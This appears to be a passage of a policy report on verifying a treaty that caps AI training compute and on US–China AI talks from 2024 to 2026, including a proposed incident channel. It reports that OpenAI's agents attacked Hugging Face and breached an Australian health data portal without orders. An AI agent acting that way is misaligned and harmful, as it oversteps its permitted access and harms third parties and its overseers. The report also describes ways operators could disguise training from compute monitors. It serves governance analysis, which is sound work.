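American leaders could accept a biological weapons ban without verification because they had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so Soviet cheating did not leave them defenceless. Similarly, a few missiles above a treaty's limit would not have decided a war. If secretly building superintelligence would give a state lasting dominance, a treaty to prevent it would require much more certainty that states were complying than a treaty to limit ordinary commercial or military AI.

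Negotiators must also agree on how much uncertainty to accept, which is partly a political question. War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, draws this lesson from the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three at most. Both numbers were political judgements. The two sides eventually banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which required intrusive inspection.

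### What an AI treaty would limit

Most proposals for an AI treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training models with more than an agreed amount of computation.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a much more detailed treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would have a veto over its decisions. The limits use floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer:

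- Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that it used only methods on an approved list.
- Further training of models that already exist could use at most 10²³ FLOP.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

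The limit of 16 chips follows from the other limits. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic often used for training. If the chips run at half their maximum speed, 16 of them reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model without permission, but would need years to train a forbidden one.

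The draft would also ban research into better training methods and faster AI chips. Members could not sell AI chips to countries that stayed out. This would give those countries a reason to join, but it would also extend today's export controls to much of the world. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

### How inspectors would check a training limit

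Under MIRI's draft, each country would first have 120 days to move its large clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer two weeks ahead. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

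A register contains only unverified claims, like the forms that chemical companies filled in about themselves. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Inspectors would therefore visit the data centres, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras, none of which needs new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). Estimates of the number of data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts range from 335 to 1,325, so inspecting them would be a job of similar size.

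Next, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing, because developers use the same chips to train models and to run finished ones (inference). The operator would record every job, and inspectors would compare the total computation recorded with what the chips could have done in that time.

Inspectors would have little room for error. At half speed, 10,000 H100s can do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only 4% of that, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the computation to rule one out. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99.6%.

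Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the recorded jobs to check whether the results match. If 4% of the records were false, checking 100 of them would have a 98% chance of exposing at least one false record. An operator could try to avoid detection by leaving the forbidden run out of the records and claiming that the chips had been idle. Inspectors would then need an independent measure of how heavily the chips had been used, such as their electricity consumption.

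Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current of a single Nvidia chip ten million times a second. From five seconds of data, they could distinguish training, inference and other kinds of computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models their classifier had not been trained on. An ordinary electricity meter would provide much less information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling, which can also keep a data centre running at full power for long periods.

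A classifier with 97% accuracy would still misclassify about 300 of 10,000 samples from an honest data centre. Since large training runs last for days or weeks, inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only persistent ones. Operators who deliberately disguise training are a bigger problem. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against operators who tried to fool them. Researchers have since begun to do so. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of making training look like inference, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) also reports such tests, using the sensors already built into the chips.

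A simpler method would be to make training impractical in data centres that are only supposed to run finished models. Chips training a large model together must exchange far more data than chips running one, so inspectors could require slow cables between the chips. This would work only until someone found a way to train well over slow connections, so MIRI's draft bans research into that.

Finally, under the draft, employees could report violations in secret, and other countries would offer asylum to them and their families. Inspectors would also interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical, so a secret project could recruit few experts without being noticed.

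### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people and three on technology.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Usable now | Participants may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Usable now | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Usable now | Others cannot easily confirm the findings |
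| Sensors that measure power use and the like | Laboratory tests | Operators may disguise their work |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Needs development | Both sides must trust the device |
| Security features inside the chips | Simple versions exist, strong ones do not | The owner or manufacturer may tamper with them |

Several imperfect detection methods can be reliable in combination. If each has a 50% chance of catching a violation and they fail independently, five of them together have a 97% chance of catching it, which is enough for the bottom row of the earlier table. But one weakness can defeat several methods at once. For example, sensors, recorders and chip security all fail if the chips are in a building that nobody knows about.

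Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical methods until engineers have built them and tested them against attacks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to withstand attacks by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they saw little progress in the year after that estimate. Until those features are ready, they want either inspectors permanently on site or the chips switched off.

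Much of the work in 2026 has tried to shorten that wait. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that rival states could quickly add to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering and leaving a cluster without requiring the two sides to trust the same chip.

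States also want to keep their models and military secrets out of inspectors' hands. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that might let one country prove to another that it ran an agreed test on the right private data, while revealing only the result.

### What hidden sites and efficient training would defeat

The table below shows how quickly a hidden cluster could break the limit if its chips ran at half speed. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement.

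| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | May be quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

A cheat with 100 to 1,000 chips could exceed the limit within weeks or months, and inspectors might never find the building. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only about 1.4 megawatts, so it could be part of an ordinary factory. But it would be of little use for a training run a hundred times larger. The checks are therefore much better at preventing a giant secret project than at enforcing the limit itself. Baker and colleagues limit their claim to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

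Chips that disappeared before the treaty began would be the hardest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that if inspectors controlled all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, at the start. But that search would be enormous. Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but has matched only 15% of the total to a particular building. Intelligence agencies and tax records could fill many of the gaps. Even if they missed only one chip in a thousand, about 20,000 would remain unaccounted for. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether states could also hide data centres under the sea.

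More efficient training would make small hidden sites more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of safety, the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100 chips to about 5 after one year and about 2 after two years. After three years, even one H100 would exceed the limit. Efficiency can also improve in jumps, as when the transformer design cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

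For this reason, MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips. But a few people with ordinary computers can do research that matters, and the results fit on a memory stick. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, from searching for covert projects to monitoring the organisations most likely to break them. The methods that check how declared chips are used would miss research that needs few chips or none, so a state could probably cheat more easily on the research restrictions than on any other part of the treaty.

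Developers can also make a model more capable without further training, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might take only 10²⁴ if the model did more computing each time someone used it. None of the existing legal thresholds it reviews covers computing done during use.

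Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously good enough at AI research for their use to be a serious danger. But by July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, the signatories of the open letter on pacing were claiming that leading companies were close to fully automating AI research. If the signatories are right, inspectors would have to know what existing models were being used for, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Monitoring use would be harder and much more intrusive than monitoring training.

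### Checking a company and checking a state

Inspectors have far more power over a company in their own country than over a foreign government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and no company can refuse them. If an AI company hid a data centre, investigators could demand its bank records, question its electricity supplier and search the building with a warrant. A government could hide one more easily because it controls the police, the power company and the records.

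Foreign inspectors need the host country's permission. Under MIRI's draft, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but would face no more than 20 such inspections a year and could reject individual inspectors. If a small cluster could be in any of 1,000 buildings, 20 random inspections would have only a 2% chance of finding it, so inspectors would first need a good tip about where to look.

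The draft also has a serious flaw in that an inspection requires the agreement of the whole Executive Council. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by having each of the two powers run its own intelligence effort, and vetoing an inspection would itself arouse suspicion.

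Whistleblowers also face much greater risks in a secret state programme. If each of 100 people on a hidden project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If the risk of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. The Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet none of its senior scientists revealed its scale until 1989. An employee of an American AI company can complain to a regulator or a newspaper and usually risks only their career. Some companies now also let outside evaluators work on their premises.

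The biggest difference between companies and states is what happens after cheating is discovered. A regulator can add a penalty that hurts only the company that cheated. A state that discovers another state cheating has to choose between sanctions, sabotage and joining the race, all of which may hurt it as well. In the earlier example, a state that could gain 30 by cheating would stay honest only if the chance of detection were at least 81%. If a company faced the same temptation but a court could also impose a fine worth 10, a 59% chance would be enough.

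Domestic regulators may not want to find violations. A government that is counting on its AI companies to compete with a foreign rival has little reason to search their data centres. The rival has a strong reason to search them, so its inspectors might be more diligent if the government let them in.

A treaty would depend on both domestic and international inspection, because the United States could promise China a limit only if it could enforce that limit on its own companies. *Who Watches?* therefore recommends starting with government oversight of AI laboratories while preparing for an international inspectorate later. Both would use much the same equipment, so governments could test it at home before relying on it abroad.

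## The United States–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China would have to lead any treaty like the one MIRI drafted. Their officials have been discussing AI since 2024, but neither government has agreed to limit what its developers build. So far the talks have produced a short commitment on nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue and a plan to warn each other about incidents.

### Geneva and Lima

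President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments called the meeting constructive, but the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

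Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. Neither had to give up much, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and the United States had already adopted a similar policy in 2022. The commitment covers only the decision, so a president who ordered a strike because an AI system had raised a false alarm would not have broken it.

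### The agreement of September 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the visit with making AI a more practical subject for the two governments. News of a planned dialogue came out on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Trump felt free to approve them because he was confident that the United States was ahead.

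Trade negotiators settled the details in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue and had already held a first session.

Both governments announced the result at the end of Xi's state visit that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical. The governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American statement uses Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but Chinese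 statements have continued to use "AI".

That difference is trivial, but a similar one arose in November over something more important.

### Shenzhen and control of military decisions

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the governments to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He also said the two countries' interests would not always coincide. His plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

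Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions no agreement on military decisions.

The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

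| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised China's misuse of AI | Protested against American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel, with "super intelligence" as the agreed term | A dialogue and an incident channel, with "AI" as the term |
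| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions (Bessent); "joint guardrails" (Trump) | AI remains under human control |

Bessent may be right despite Beijing's silence, since leaders discuss more than their governments publish and Xi's general principle could cover weapons. But both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024, and they had an obvious opportunity to publish this one too. On the day of the meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Unless Beijing confirms Bessent's account, it can deny having promised anything about other weapons.

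Bessent's wording also leaves the agreement's scope unclear. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target, while "major military actions" might mean only the start of a campaign. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the narrower meaning. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, so that humans would be involved only formally.

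Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that this was new for him and that he gave no details. The day before, he had told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI regulation. The two positions are compatible if he will accept only rules that Washington has negotiated directly with Beijing. China says it wants the United Nations to have the central role.

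### How a company's accident becomes a matter between states

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders from any government. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. As an American ally, Australia had good reason to believe that this was an accident, but China might be less sure about such an intrusion. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either Washington or Beijing could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

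OpenAI could talk to Hugging Face directly, but if its agents got into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would want an explanation from Washington. International law does not usually hold a state responsible for a private company's actions unless the state directed them. But Chinese investigators could not easily tell whether the US government had directed the intrusion, especially since that government is a customer of the same companies.

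Careless companies can therefore create a risk of conflict, but they have little reason to consider it when deciding how much to spend on safety, because they would not bear the consequences of a diplomatic crisis.

### What an incident channel needs

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. A government can't warn another country about an accident it hasn't heard of. According to its incident report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, normally gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if lives are at risk. Chinese rules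 give network operators only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents.

The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that copied patient records without damaging anything would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warnings, but it requires each side to disclose more and could make urgent messages harder to notice among routine ones.

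The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Their task was easier than the one the United States and China face with AI, because both sides knew what a detonation was. Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides AI incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks news of anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both the American and Chinese leaders.

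Triolo also wanted dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. A diplomat on night duty could pass on a message, but probably couldn't judge whether computer logs showed an agent acting alone. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

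Finally, Triolo said that the channel's survival would depend on how it protected sensitive information. To prove that an intrusion was an accident, American officials might have to hand over logs that show how the agent breaks into networks. Chinese officials might have to admit which of their systems the agent had entered. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a few facts to share, such as when the incident began, which addresses the agent was using and how to shut it out.

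The channel must also be reliable, because an attacker could use it to lie. Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in one of its networks and at first thinks there is a 50% chance the intrusion is deliberate. It expects a deliberate attacker to falsely report an accident 30% of the time. The table shows how a report, or the lack of one, would change its estimate.

| Share of real accidents that Washington reports in time | Chance of a deliberate attack if Washington reports an accident | Chance of a deliberate attack if Washington says nothing |
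|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 33% | 64% |
| 90% | 25% | 88% |

In the first row, a report gives Beijing no information, because an attacker is as likely to send one as a government that has had an accident. In the last row, a report halves Beijing's suspicion, but if none arrives, the intrusion looks much more like an attack than it would if there were no channel. The arrangement between the governments is therefore limited by the companies' ability to notice their own accidents. If OpenAI took a week to notice what its agents had done, a channel with a good record could make that accident more dangerous.

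### Low exposure and a small gain

Neither side risks much by joining such a channel. Suppose each country gets 4 if both send honest warnings and 3 if neither does. A country that sends warnings but receives none gets 2.8, and one that only receives them gets 3.2. The trust threshold is 0.2, compared with 0.6 in the original stag hunt, so even very suspicious governments can take part. Joining is easy partly because it changes little. Cooperation raises each side's payoff by only 1 here, compared with 5 in the stag hunt.

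A government also gains little by cheating, because hiding an accident spares it embarrassment but does not improve its AI. A government that secretly broke a limit on capabilities, however, might pull ahead, and Trump clearly believes that would be valuable. On the day he announced the guardrails, he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

Accidents and misuse by third parties are the clearest risks the two countries share. Bessent has suggested discussing agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Relative gains hardly matter here, because stopping a terrorist barely changes the balance between the United States and China. Each government can also act on a warning without inspecting the other's data centres.

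China would object to a limit on AI capabilities that preserved the American lead, and the United States would object to one that let China catch up. Any such limit would also need verification methods that engineers are still developing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, observed that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause is hard to arrange between a leader and a laggard in roughly that position.

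Even rules on misuse could affect competition between American and Chinese companies. Many leading Chinese models are free to download, so their developers can't withdraw a dangerous ability after release. Strict rules on such abilities would restrict these developers more than American companies that sell access to their models. Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. His claim about the source of attacks overlooks the one by OpenAI's agents in July. If Washington uses the safety talks to argue against Chinese products, Beijing will have reason to treat the talks as part of the competition.

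Trust is harder to establish, and much of it now depends on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But Trump's party had just lost both houses of Congress, and an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thought this left him less room to deliver what he had promised.

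Earlier channels between the two countries have failed during crises. In 1998 their armed forces set up regular talks to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. These stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs could also interrupt it.

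### A first step, or talk that changes nothing

McGuire thought the dialogue could build confidence, but that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wanted the governments to begin by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. This resembles Jervis's advice to split a large bargain into small ones. But Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

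Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, offered a less hopeful reading, telling Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent has said much the same. On this view, the talks make the race safer without giving anyone a reason to leave it. They could also weaken the case for slowing down. If the channel raises the payoff from joint racing in the stag hunt from 3 to 4, because accidents are less likely to start a conflict, the trust threshold for a slowdown rises from 0.6 to 0.67.

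Small steps can build trust, but slowly. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing would keep to a slowdown. Suppose also that a government that would keep to it reports 90% of its serious incidents, while one that intends to race reports 80%, because it gives up little by reporting. One honest report then raises Washington's estimate only to 53%. Four in a row raise it to 62%, just above the original threshold of 60%, but discovering one concealed incident would cancel the effect of about six honest reports.

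A larger concession would reveal more about a government's intentions. If a government that intended to race would let foreign experts test its unreleased models 30% of the time, and one that would keep to a slowdown would do so 90% of the time, allowing one test would raise the estimated probability that a government would keep to a slowdown from 50% to 75%. Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent proposed, is a much smaller concession.

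The hopeful reading would look stronger if one government warned the other about an embarrassing incident before journalists found out, if the channel stayed open during a crisis over Taiwan, or if China confirmed the military agreement in writing. Follow-up between the armed forces would also help. They hold their own talks on crisis communication and last met for them in early November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The sceptics will have the better case if Washington or Beijing learns of the next intrusion from a newspaper, or if each meeting only sets a date for another.

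There is little evidence either way so far. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened its chip controls, which suggests the talks can survive some friction. It is unclear whether the second session of the AI dialogue, due by the end of November, took place separately from the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AI will compete for their attention with unfinished tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January.
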